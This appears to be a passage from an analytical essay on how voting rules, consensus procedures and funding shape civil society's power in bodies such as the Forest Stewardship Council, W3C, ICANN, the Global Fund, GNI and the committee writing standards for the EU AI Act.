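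Finally, the calculation is open to Bachrach and Baratz's objection to studies of decisions, because it covers only motions put to a vote and misses issues that never reach the board. GNI's charter gives the NGOs some protection by letting any director raise a vote. However, the executive director prepares the budget and recommends new members, and committees help develop policy, so much of the choice among options may happen before the board votes.

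### Chamber voting at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certified timber, does publish some of its votes, and they show both alliances and agenda-setting. It uses chamber voting, in which each constituency holds a fixed share of the total vote, however many members it has. FSC divides its members into an environmental, a social and an economic chamber, each with a third of the vote. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the vote and members from poorer countries hold the other half. Organisations hold 90% of the vote in each half and individual members 10%.

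The weighting matters because the chambers differ in size. ATIBT (2017), a tropical timber trade association, reported that economic members made up 37% of those registered at the 2017 general assembly in Vancouver, environmental members 17% and social members 15%. The rest were staff or people with no recorded chamber. With one vote each, the economic members present could have outvoted the other two chambers combined.

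A motion needs two-thirds of the total vote and a simple majority in every chamber. The majority requirement gives each chamber a veto, which the two-thirds requirement alone might not do. The three chambers have equal weight, so the total is the average of their percentages. If two chambers vote unanimously in favor and the third is wholly opposed, the motion gets 66.7%.

FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017) gives chamber figures for sixteen motions that went to a ballot. The double test changed the result for five of them. The table lists these five, followed by a sixth motion that shows how the other two chambers used their votes.

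| 2017 motion | Economic yes | Environmental yes | Social yes | Overall yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19: a strategy on forest restoration | 33.5% | 72.5% | 96.4% | 67.5% |
| 25: digital maps of certified forests | 41.8% | 95.7% | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| 27: guidelines on humane animal management | 35.0% | 91.5% | 80.6% | 69.0% |
| 38: Indigenous cultural landscapes | 47.5% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| 30: a more active role in government policy | 55.5% | 56.7% | 80.0% | 64.1% |
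| 8: public consultations on FSC's rules | 69.3% | 37.9% | 39.9% | 49.0% |

The first four motions had the necessary two-thirds overall but failed because the economic chamber opposed them. Motion 30 won a majority in every chamber but still failed because its average support fell short of two-thirds. It would have passed if the environmental chamber had supported it as strongly as the social chamber did.

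The veto worked in the other direction on Motion 8, which most economic members wanted but the environmental and social chambers rejected. If the voters had matched the attendance figures and each vote had counted equally, about 55% would have been in favour. Chamber voting seems to have protected the NGOs and unions from being outvoted, although the calculation is rough because the published percentages already include the weights for region and type of member.

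The social chamber, which represents groups such as unions and Indigenous organisations, gained less from the arrangement than its third of the vote suggests. It could block proposals, but it mostly wanted to pass new ones. Twelve of the sixteen balloted motions failed, eleven of them with the social chamber's support. Nine of the twelve won more than half of the overall vote and would have passed under a simple majority with the same chamber weights.

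Grant Rosoman, a Greenpeace adviser who had attended eight assemblies, blamed the economic chamber's tactics. In the Mongabay commentary *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose* (2017), he said the chamber voted as a bloc and raised so many red "no" cards that people called them the "red sea". He said companies rejected other chambers' priorities without explaining why or joining the negotiations that normally preceded a vote. He also thought some certified pulp and paper companies were trying to keep competitors from getting certified.

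The ballots partly support him. A majority of the economic chamber opposed five proposals that both other chambers favoured: the first four in the table and one on how to weight the chambers' votes in board elections. But 47.5% of the chamber's vote favoured the motion on Indigenous cultural landscapes, and a shift of about three percentage points would have carried it. The assembly also passed a separate motion, number 71, in support of the same concept. A veto can thus lead to a second proposal that the opponents can accept. Rosoman himself noted that the FSC was already developing a restoration strategy, so losing motion 19 may have changed little in practice.

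### What a veto protects

Blocking power is more useful to civil society when the existing rule is strict. In 2014, FSC members passed motion 65, which called for protecting intact forest landscapes (large areas of forest with little sign of human disturbance) inside certified concessions. Timber companies later had difficulty applying it, and ATIBT brought three related motions to the 2017 assembly. Only motion 34 passed. It required regional studies of the effects of protection and had the support of WWF and Greenpeace. The companies could not loosen the 2014 commitment without the agreement of a majority of the environmental chamber.

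The members did not agree on a different approach until 2025. Motion 45 then replaced fixed protection thresholds with management based on outcomes, after months of work with NGOs, Indigenous representatives and scientists, according to the timber company Interholco's *FSC General Assembly adopts motion to update Intact Forest Landscape conservation* (2025). Interholco welcomed this as the end of nearly a decade of stalemate, though environmental groups might see part of that stalemate as their veto working as intended. Under the voting rule, any replacement needed a majority of the environmental vote.

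The veto can also protect existing members from newcomers. In 2017 the members voted on creating a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. The proposal won 60% of the vote in the social chamber, but only 14% in the environmental chamber and 7% in the economic chamber. A similar motion failed in 2025. Interholco reports that members strongly supported Indigenous rights but worried about making the system more complicated. Members may also have had a less public reason, since four equal chambers would reduce each existing chamber's share from a third to a quarter. Groups with a fixed share of the vote have reason to oppose dividing it further, even with groups they consider allies.

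### The order of business in 2025

The FSC's tenth assembly, held in Panama City in October 2025, had 42 motions before it. Sixteen passed, twenty failed and six never reached a vote, partly because the assembly ran out of time (Robinson, 2025, *FSC General Assembly 2025*). The successful motions include easier certification for Indigenous groups, stronger protection of forests with high conservation value, and a plan for digital tracking of certified wood (FSC, 2025).

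In 2025 the FSC used the same voting rule as in 2017 but changed how members set the order of voting. In 2017 it drew up a priority list for each chamber and took one motion from each in turn. The 2025 rules of procedure (FSC, 2025) put constitutional motions first and ranked the rest by a survey in which every member's answer counted equally. The FSC explained that its weighting rules applied to votes on motions, not to setting priorities.

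This gives larger chambers more influence over which proposals are heard in time. A motion that the assembly does not reach is lost as if it had been voted down, and members could not submit new ones during the week. The change could therefore partly undo the protection that chamber voting provides without changing the voting rule. Nobody has shown that it did so in 2025. FSC lists Motion 29, on how the organisation handles complaints, among those that never came to a vote, but it does not report how each chamber ranked it.

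A request to amend a motion also needed signatures from ten members of each of the three chambers, and each chamber could select only one motion for amendment during the week. These rules reward proposals that already have wide agreement and make it hard for one chamber to rescue a motion at the last minute.

Public information also doesn't show whether the double test changed any result in 2025, so the 2017 ballots remain the better evidence. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) gives the titles of the motions but restricts full details to members.

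### The Global Fund's two blocs

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programmes in poorer countries, has twenty voting seats on its board. Its bylaws divide them into two blocs, each with different kinds of member. One has eight seats for donors, one for private companies and one for private foundations. The other has seven seats for developing countries and three for civil society: one for NGOs from developing countries, one for NGOs from developed countries, and one for communities affected by the diseases. If consensus fails, a motion needs the votes of two-thirds of those present in each bloc.

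With everyone present, a motion needs seven of the ten votes in each bloc, so four members of either bloc can stop it. The three civil society delegates therefore need only one developing country in their bloc to join them. If the rule were two-thirds of the whole board, a motion would need fourteen votes, and civil society would need four allies to block it.

The Banzhaf index does not reflect this advantage. All twenty members have the same number of swings, so the civil society delegates have 15% of the power, the same as under a simple majority. But their blocking power is much greater. One delegate switching from yes to no would defeat 48% of passing combinations, compared with 21% under a simple majority of eleven. Their initiating power is again lower, because only 3% of all combinations pass, compared with 41%. To get a proposal approved, civil society needs the votes of at least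 four of the seven developing countries and seven members of the donor bloc.

The rule's usefulness also depends on the issue. Developing countries are natural allies of civil society in a dispute with donors about funding. But if civil society wants money for services to drug users or sex workers whom a government prosecutes, that government may be its main opponent, even though both sit in the same bloc.

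### ICANN's Empowered Community

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, gave its members new powers in 2016, when the United States government ended its oversight. The board continued to run the organisation, but a new legal entity, the Empowered Community, gained the right to reject certain board decisions, approve changes to the most important bylaws, and dismiss directors.

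Five groups take part in its decisions. They represent the organisations that allocate internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .de, the organisations concerned with generic domains such as .com, governments, and individual internet users. Non-commercial organisations belong to the generic domains group, where they share influence with domain sellers and other businesses.

Dismissing the entire board requires the support of four groups, with no more than one objecting. Any two groups can therefore block a dismissal by abstaining, but the users' committee can neither force nor block one alone. Approving a change to the fundamental bylaws requires three supporters and no more than one objector. An objection counts for more than an abstention in this vote, because a change with three supporters passes if one of the other two groups objects and the other abstains, but fails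 if both object.

The users' committee has one power it can use without allies. It selects one member of the ICANN board and can remove that person with a three-quarters vote. This lets the committee initiate a change, though only to one board seat. It also makes it harder for the rest of the board to win over the users' representative, because the committee can replace a director who stops listening to it. Most of the Empowered Community's other powers let it block a budget or bylaw that the board has already chosen.

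The bylaws of ICANN and the Global Fund establish who could block a decision, but they don't record how members have voted or give any example of a result that the rules changed. The comparison with the FSC's 2017 ballots is therefore limited to how the rules are designed.

The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* also protect ICANN's contracts with domain registries and sellers that were in force on 1 October 2016 from challenges on the ground that they exceed ICANN's mission. Even a united community cannot use that argument to reopen the terms of those contracts.

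## What happens to dissenters when a body decides by consensus?

Voting rules matter only when a body votes. The boards of the Global Network Initiative and the Global Fund vote only if they fail to reach consensus, and some bodies that write technical standards hardly vote at all. Without a vote, what happens to a member in the minority depends on what the body means by "consensus".

### Three meanings of consensus

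Suppose ten members consider a proposal. Seven support it, two have no opinion and one objects.

If consensus means unanimity, every member must support the proposal, so the two abstentions alone would defeat it. If consensus means that nobody sustains an objection, the abstentions don't block the proposal, and it fails only while the one opponent keeps objecting. If that member gives in after months of argument, it passes.

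In its third sense, consensus is a chair's judgement that the group has dealt with the objections properly. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, combines the second and third senses. Its rules (W3C, 2023) define consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection from anybody. If a group cannot reach this, its chair may still record a decision once satisfied that the group has duly considered the dissenters' legitimate concerns. Under the rules, dissenters "cannot stop a group's work" just by saying they cannot live with a decision.

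Only unanimity gives every member an unconditional veto. Under the second meaning, members have a veto if they are willing to keep objecting and the body has no way to override them. Under the third, members have a right to have their objections heard.

### The dispute over encrypted video

W3C has more than 400 member organisations, including browser makers, film companies, libraries and advocacy groups. In 2013 one member, the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), learned that W3C was working on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface that lets web pages play encrypted films and television. EME connects the browser to separate, usually proprietary software that unlocks the video and limits what the viewer can do with it. Such limits are known as digital rights management (DRM).

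EFF registered a formal objection, which W3C's rules require it to answer formally. After concluding that the largest companies and W3C's leaders were committed to EME, EFF offered a compromise. By its account, it would stop opposing EME if W3C's members signed a covenant limiting their use of laws like Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which can penalise people who bypass DRM even for lawful purposes, such as looking for security flaws. Members could use such laws only if they also had some other legal claim, such as copyright infringement. EFF modelled the covenant on W3C's existing requirement that members promise not to enforce their patents against people who implemented its standards.

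EFF included the proposal in an objection to extending the working group's charter, the document that authorised the group's work. W3C convened a task force, and members exchanged hundreds of emails over several months without agreeing. In April 2016 W3C let the group carry on, explaining that it generally allows existing groups to continue their chartered work when there is no consensus. EFF therefore needed the companies' agreement to add a covenant, but they could continue without one over its objection.

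EFF then asked the working group to discuss the covenant before finishing the standard. The group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, replied that the subject was outside its charter. Members had debated the covenant at length elsewhere, but the working group never had to take a position on it.

Opposition grew over the following year. Hall (2016) filed a formal objection for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another American advocacy group, because EME had no covenant to protect security research. By early 2017, Le Hégaret (2017), a W3C staff member, counted "23 or so" objections to a further extension of the charter. When W3C asked its members to review the finished text that spring, the dissenters included the German National Library, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People and Brave, a new browser company. EFF reported that CDT proposed a much narrower covenant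 that would protect only researchers who revealed leaks of users' private data. By EFF's account, Netflix's representative dismissed the idea and W3C's chief executive effectively ended the discussion.

W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, made the decision. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sorted the objections into seven groups. Berners-Lee considered four groups answered, two of them after the editors had reorganised or clarified the text, and overruled the other three. One of the overruled objections was to the lack of a covenant. He reasoned that members had strongly supported starting the work without one, so a minority's request should not block the result.

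W3C had rejected the covenant because members had not reached consensus on it. Halpin (2017), one of the objectors, pointed out that by the same logic, the Director could have said there was no consensus for making EME a standard, given the number of formal objections.

### The appeal

EFF filed the first appeal ever made against a decision by the Director. EFF (2017) argued that W3C had never put the covenant to its members, and asked for a poll on whether to negotiate one before EME became a standard. An appeal needed the support of 5% of the member organisations to go to a vote, and at the end of July Mercier (2017) announced for W3C that EFF's appeal had passed that threshold. The vote, however, was only on whether to approve or reject the Director's decision.

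According to W3C (2017), 108 members supported the EME decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Support was 58.4% of the 185 votes, or 65.5% excluding abstentions. Under a rule requiring two-thirds of the votes for or against, EME would have needed 110 votes, two more than it got, although members might have voted differently under that rule. Fewer than half of W3C's members voted, and the supporters made up at most 27% of the membership. W3C has no constituencies, so it had no equivalent of the Global Network Initiative's double majority to show whether support extended beyond companies.

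W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned from the organisation.

### W3C's defence

W3C maintained that the covenant failed on its merits, saying that work on EME continued only after "the overwhelming majority of participants" rejected it. That is hard to reconcile with EFF's complaint that members never had a say. W3C also says members "voted on" a version of the covenant that differed from the one EFF had published. The two sides may be describing the same events and disagreeing about whether they amounted to a formal decision. Outsiders cannot check, because member representatives' discussions and votes are confidential. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) quotes EFF's Cory Doctorow as saying that W3C's leaders had censured EFF for disclosing even the approximate proportions of a vote.

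Berners-Lee's defence was that W3C had little power. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), he argued that if W3C refused to endorse EME, browser makers would develop it elsewhere, or film companies would move viewers to their own apps, which could collect more data about them. He said the covenant failed partly because of a "lack of leverage" and partly because the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue researchers.

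EFF thought W3C was valuable to the companies because it was the only forum that could produce a shared DRM standard. Many overlapping patents cover DRM, and W3C's patent policy bound several of the main owners. If EFF was right, W3C could have asked for something in return. But almost all browsers already supported EME by 2016, before it became an official standard, so by then the companies had less to lose if W3C refused.

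W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, made a different case in *Reflections on the EME debate* (2017). He said that critics had raised valid problems with security, privacy and accessibility in early drafts, and that the working group had fixed them. If he is right, the critics' seats pass the empty-seat test on those points, though the critics did not win the covenant. The changes the Director requested in 2017 are weaker evidence, because they mostly gathered existing privacy requirements into one place. W3C conceded that the standard could not technically enforce those requirements, and EFF objected that without a covenant, researchers could not safely check whether companies met them.

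### A council replaces the Director

Since the dispute, W3C has stopped relying on one person to rule on formal objections. Under the 2023 rules, anyone can file one, including people outside W3C's member organisations. W3C's staff have up to 90 days to look for a solution that satisfies the objector. If they fail, they set up a council drawn from W3C's Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group. The council can decide by simple majority if it cannot reach consensus. It must publish its reasons, along with any minority opinion, and member organisations can appeal the decision.

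This gives dissenters a written answer from a group of people, but under W3C's guidance they are still responsible for making a convincing case, partly to save time and partly to stop people bringing every disagreement to the council. W3C also tells council members to consider that objections often come from people whose views were under-represented when the original decision was made. No council seats are reserved for such people, and W3C's member organisations elect members of both bodies with one vote each.

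By July 2026, W3C listed ten formal cases. The council overruled the objections in five and upheld one, which concerned a plan to declare obsolete a standard for making devices vibrate. In three others, every eligible council member accepted the staff's recommendation without full deliberations, and the council delegated the last to W3C's chief executive. These figures probably understate how often objectors get some of what they want, because cases that the staff resolve first never reach the council.

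Further changes that took effect in August 2025 added an earlier stage for resolving disagreements over charters, where EFF's covenant ran into trouble (W3C, 2025). They also raised the threshold for winning an appeal when few members vote, which makes it harder for a small, determined group to overturn a decision.

### Do Not Track

In W3C's other long dispute, over online tracking, privacy groups wanted a new standard and much of the advertising industry did not. Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a signal asking them not to track the user across the web. Several browsers had it by 2012, but it had no effect unless sites chose to respect it.

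W3C formed a working group in 2011 to define the Do Not Track signal and what a site should do on receiving it. Members included browser makers, publishers, advertisers, search engines and privacy groups. Sixty people attended its meeting in Washington in April 2012, including academics and people from EU and US policy circles. Afterwards Mozilla's *Zeroing in on DNT:1* (2012) reported that the technical design was nearly complete and that the group had two proposals "with lots in common".

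The harder question was which companies would have to stop collecting data. An opinion piece in AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, complained that the plan would restrict independent advertising firms but still let Google and Facebook gather data through their buttons on other sites. That is the view of the firms that expected to lose, but it helps explain why compromise was difficult, since any exception for one kind of company could move advertising money away from another.

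In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, left W3C's Do Not Track working group. Peter Swire, one of the group's two chairs, had left earlier that month, and Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* (2013) reported that he and others doubted the project's prospects. W3C promised to go on "with renewed momentum" and produced texts that were ready for companies to try out, but few did. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) records that deployment was too limited to justify further work, and W3C closed the group in January 2019.

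The companies that tracked users gained most from the delay, because they could continue for more than seven years without an agreed definition of what the signal required. Large sites that collected data directly from their visitors stood to lose little from either outcome. The talks may also have given lawmakers a reason to wait, though this is hard to establish. In its last phase the group was trying to adapt the signal to consent requirements in EU privacy law, so by then it was responding to rules that legislators had set.

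In these disputes, formal dissent mattered much less than whether the standard needed the dissenters' cooperation. W3C could overrule EFF because browser makers would implement EME whether or not EFF approved. It could finish the Do Not Track texts without the advertisers, but it could not make websites obey the signal, so the advertisers could block the standard in practice without having to block it inside the group.

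### Who benefits when nobody agrees

When a body fails to agree, existing arrangements continue, which favors members who are content with them. Suppose privacy rules range from 0 (none) to 10 (strictest), the current rule is 2, and each member prefers whichever rule is closest to its own ideal. Privacy groups want 9, browser makers want 6 and advertisers want 3. If every member must agree, the new rule can be no stricter than 4, however many privacy groups join, because the advertisers will reject anything further from their ideal than the current rule. If the advertisers' ideal were 2, no change would be possible.

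The advantage should reverse when the current rule is strict. If that rule is 8, the privacy groups will accept nothing looser, so the advertisers cannot loosen it.

EME is a partial test of this, because W3C had no DRM standard when the dispute began and EFF was content with that. On the simple model, EFF should have been able to keep things as they were. It failed because W3C's rules let the Director overrule a sustained objection, and because he treated the group's charter, rather than the absence of a standard, as the starting point. Refusing to standardize EME would have preserved only W3C's neutrality, since browsers already supported it.

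The Forest Stewardship Council's strict 2014 motion on intact forests is a better example of the reverse case, although the council votes by chamber and does not require consensus. Its environmental chamber had a veto that no chair or director could override, and the rule the chamber was defending already bound the certified companies.

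## Who pays for civil society to take part, and does it matter?

A member of a consensus body can keep objecting only as long as it can afford to take part. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued with W3C over encrypted video for about four years. Many smaller groups could not have paid someone to follow the email discussions for that long.

Money can weaken a civil society seat in three ways. Whoever funds the governance body's staff and meetings can threaten to stop. Each member has to pay fees and travel costs and, above all, give up working time, so a group may hold a seat that it lacks the resources to use. A funder who pays many of the group's salaries for its other work may also influence what its delegate is willing to say.

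### The Global Network Initiative's budget

Company members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) pay annual fees on a sliding scale based on revenue, according to GNI's *Join GNI*. A company can also join as an observer for a year at 30% of the full fee. Under the charter, NGOs, investors and academic institutions pay only nominal dues. These low dues keep membership affordable for small human rights groups but leave GNI dependent on other income.

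GNI's latest available tax return, for 2024, shows how dependent. Siviq's *Global Network Initiative Inc*, which reproduces the return, gives revenue of $1,312,303.

| Income in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants | $196,686 | 15.0% |
| Other contributions, including company dues and foundation grants | $1,067,032 | 81.3% |
| Assessor fees | $32,200 | 2.5% |
| Investment income | $16,385 | 1.2% |

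The return does not separate company dues from foundation grants, so companies contributed at most about 81%. Their share must be lower, because the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network (the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder) gave core support that year, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Annual Report 2024*. Ford's next grant was $300,000 over two years, and half of that would equal 11% of GNI's 2024 revenue.

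The charter gives the NGOs some control over company dues. A change to the companies' funding commitments needs a super-majority, so two NGO directors can block a cut, although no increase can pass without the votes of three company directors. But a company that leaves stops paying, and the charter requires the board to plan work that reflects "the level of company participation and available funding". Directors who want stricter assessments therefore have to consider what GNI would lose if a large company resigned.

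GNI's savings reduce this pressure. At the end of 2024 it held about $1.18 million that donors had not earmarked, enough for roughly ten months of spending, so no single company could close it quickly. But the savings had shrunk by a fifth that year. ProPublica's *Global Network Initiative* shows that revenue had also fallen by a fifth since 2020, while membership has since passed 100.

One response has been to sell services. In 2024 GNI began organising consultations with human rights groups for companies that paid a fee, including one that operated in Myanmar. Its managing director described this as a new source of revenue and a way to build trust. If such a customer were also a member, GNI would earn money from a company whose compliance its board had to judge.

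### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Each company chooses an independent assessor from GNI's accredited list to review how the company handles government demands, and negotiates the fee directly with the assessor. In 2024 there were thirteen accredited assessors for a cycle of fourteen company assessments, so an assessor that displeased a client could lose much of its GNI work.

The charter has some protections against this, though they don't change who pays the assessor. Assessors must sign a contract with GNI, and any member can raise a new concern about an assessor's independence, which the board settles by a simple majority that need not include any company votes. Since 2024, a group chosen at random from GNI's accountability committee has also conducted the first review of each assessment, so the company cannot choose those reviewers.

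There is good evidence from another field that such payments matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

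The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much difference payment alone made. GNI could still copy the arrangement by collecting assessment fees along with the dues and assigning the assessors itself.

### The cost of writing AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management and data governance, and leaves much of the detail to "harmonised standards". A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations with a joint committee, JTC 21, to write them. The Act's separate Advisory Forum, which includes civil society, gives advice but does not write standards.

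CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants for its report *Bias baked in* (2025), mainly by searching LinkedIn.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
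| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The campaign group's headline figure of 55% for corporate members includes consultants as well as companies, but companies alone fall short of a majority. The group has a reason to include consultants, who need not disclose whose interests they are paid to represent. Its method could still overstate consultants' share, because they find clients on LinkedIn and so have more reason than NGO staff to advertise their committee work there.

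The European Commission (2025) confirmed to the campaigners that industry still made up the majority of the full list of more than 200 experts. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and argued that its efforts to include civil society had already produced results.

The number of participants matters because the work is spread across several dozen items and five working groups. If each of the thirteen civil society participants covered one group, each group would have fewer than three on average, against about sixteen people from companies and consultancies. Most of the civil society participants pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), most experts described the barriers to civil society participation, including the time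 commitment, as prohibitive.

Large companies can also pay to take part several times over. CEN and CENELEC work through national standards bodies, and a company can join the body of every country where it has a branch by paying each membership fee. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". In a body that decides by consensus, this can make one company's view look like agreement across Europe.

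National delegations vote on draft standards, following positions that their national committees have agreed. Civil society is even scarcer on those committees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two civil society members among the 89 on Britain's AI committee, and found that civil society made up 4% of the French one. It also found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the agreed national position, whatever their employer wanted, but they could still influence the discussion that produced it.

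### Public money without a vote

The EU has tried to correct this imbalance since 2012 through Regulation 1025/2012, which provides public funding for organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in European standards work. These "Annex III organisations" take their name from the annex that sets out who qualifies. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, represents workers.

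Annex III organisations have no vote on the final standard. The regulation requires the standards organisations to encourage and facilitate their participation at several stages, including when members propose and discuss new work, comment on drafts and revise existing standards. An Annex III organisation can therefore propose wording and argue for it in the working groups, but this is placation or below on Arnstein's ladder, because the national delegations can still vote for a text that it opposes.

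It may be worth more than that in practice, because working groups try to settle the text by consensus before it goes to a vote, and a well-prepared expert can change a clause without a vote. The few civil society experts on JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. They may be right, but they were judging their own work and gave no example of a clause they had changed. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, was more cautious and said the votes would show whether the extra participation had any impact.

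Public funding also does not cover participation in the international bodies where much of the text originates. More than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 closely resembled international standards from ISO and IEC, where Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend. Corporate representatives edited six of the seven international standards that listed an editor.

The international definition of risk shows why this matters. One expert said it could have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against their own "opportunity and profit". The Commission confirmed that a leading ISO standard on managing AI treated risk as a matter for the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the expert, nobody had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to write standards for a law. The challenge seems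 to have resulted more from the AI Act than from anyone having a seat, but it also suggests that a consumer or union expert involved earlier would have had something to object to.

Civil society could use extra money to join the national committees that decide how delegations vote. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, described how a network at Lund University supported membership of Sweden's national AI standards committee. They invited all the university's employees to get involved and argued that academics should take part far more. A university can pay a membership fee more easily than a small NGO can, although its researchers may have their own ties to industry.

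### The groups' other income

A delegate may attend free of charge and still work for an organisation that depends on companies represented on the same body. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's support for academic research with the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies.

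In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group to advise on AI ethics. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, at least nine of its academic and civil society members were affiliated with institutions that had funding ties, often worth millions of euros, to large technology companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got a place only after one of its member unions withdrew.

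These figures show that company money is common among the people who might hold civil society seats, but not that it changed anyone's views. A large university may receive millions for robotics without the money affecting what its ethicist says in Brussels, and an academic with no company grant may sincerely oppose regulation.

Philanthropy raises a related problem when the donor's wealth comes from AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic.

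Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of shares in one AI company and gives away 5% of their value each year. If a new safety rule lowered the share price by 10%, the foundation's annual grants would fall from $50 million to $45 million, so its grantees would have a small financial interest in the company's success. It is hard to say which way this would push them, because the donor might dislike strict rules or might welcome ones that smaller competitors could not afford to meet. Many donors also give because they worry about the technology that made them rich.

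### Does funding change positions?

The best evidence comes from American rule-making in general, not from AI. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues matched more than a decade of grants from large companies' foundations with comments on proposed federal rules. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than those of other non-profits.

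Regulators seem to have taken notice of comments from companies' grantees. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comments. A body that treats an NGO's support as independent confirmation of what a company says could therefore be misled if the company funds the NGO.

The study cannot fully separate two explanations. Grants may lead non-profits to adopt the company's view, or companies may give to groups that already share it, and the money then pays for staff to express it. The timing fits both. The difference is important for the individual delegate, because only the first explanation involves a change of mind, but it matters less for the body, where groups that agree with companies can afford to speak more often than groups that don't in either case.

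The pressure on a delegate depends partly on how much of their organization's budget comes from one donor. An NGO with a $1 million budget might get 40% of it from one technology company. If the NGO sees a one-in-four chance of losing that grant by supporting a strict rule, the expected cost is $100,000, perhaps one or two salaries. If the company provided only 5% of the budget, the expected cost at the same odds would be $12,500. Eight technology companies giving 5% each would not be much safer than the single large donor, since a strict rule could offend all of them at once.

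Donors can also influence what a group works on without changing its opinions. The MacArthur Foundation's *Global Network Initiative* page lists a $35,000 grant to the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2025 for a dialogue on AI governance and related activities. This is not improper, and GNI may well have wanted to hold the dialogue anyway. But a group that depends on such grants will find it easier to work on the subjects that foundations choose. The share of GNI's net assets that donors had restricted rose from 4% to 21% during 2024.

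### Who can cut off the money?

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) argued in *Civil Society* that groups need sustainable resources to protect their independence in AI governance. But every source of money has someone who controls it, so it matters whether the people who could stop the payments are also the people the group is supposed to check.

A levy works best where companies need something from the body that collects it. ICANN gets most of its income from fees that domain registries and sellers must pay under their contracts. It spends some of this on travel for members of its users' committee and some non-commercial volunteers, and on a fellowship programme that brings newcomers to its meetings. A domain seller that dislikes what these people say cannot withhold its fees without breaching the contract its business depends on.

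ICANN itself can reduce the support, because its board adopts the budget. The volunteers are therefore fairly well protected from the companies but less so from the organisation they are meant to hold to account. The Empowered Community can reject a budget, but the users' committee cannot do so alone, and the other groups are unlikely to help in a dispute over airfares. GNI's dues resemble a levy but are weaker, because a company can lawfully stop paying by resigning.

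With an endowment, funding no longer depends on a donor's yearly decision. At a payout of 4%, a fund of $3.75 million would provide $150,000 a year indefinitely, which matches the yearly average of Ford's current grant to GNI. Replacing all of GNI's 2024 revenue would take a fund of about $33 million. Meta used a similar arrangement, a trust, to pay for its Oversight Board. The donor still decides how large the fund is and whether to add to it, so the money may run short if costs grow.

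A group can also own a source of income. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, controls the registry that manages .org domain names. In 2025 the registry contributed $58 million of the Internet Society's $66.2 million in revenue. No technology company or government decides each year whether to renew this funding, but the registry needs its contract with ICANN to keep running .org. Few campaign groups could acquire anything comparable.

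Public grants protect civil society groups from company pressure but expose them to pressure from governments. Companies cannot cancel the EU's funding for Annex III organisations, but the Commission provides that funding and also has the final word on harmonised standards. Each interest has only one accredited organisation, so members who think theirs has become too accommodating have no obvious rival to support. For a seat to be contestable in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense, it would have to be at least possible to replace the organisation that holds it.

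The source of public money matters particularly at GNI, which helps companies resist unjustified government demands. A grant from the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US Congress, helped pay for GNI's first members' meeting and for members from poorer countries to attend. GNI supported 17 NGO and academic members from 13 countries at that meeting. If Congress cut the endowment's budget, European and American groups could probably still attend, but some of the groups with the most direct experience of censorship might not.

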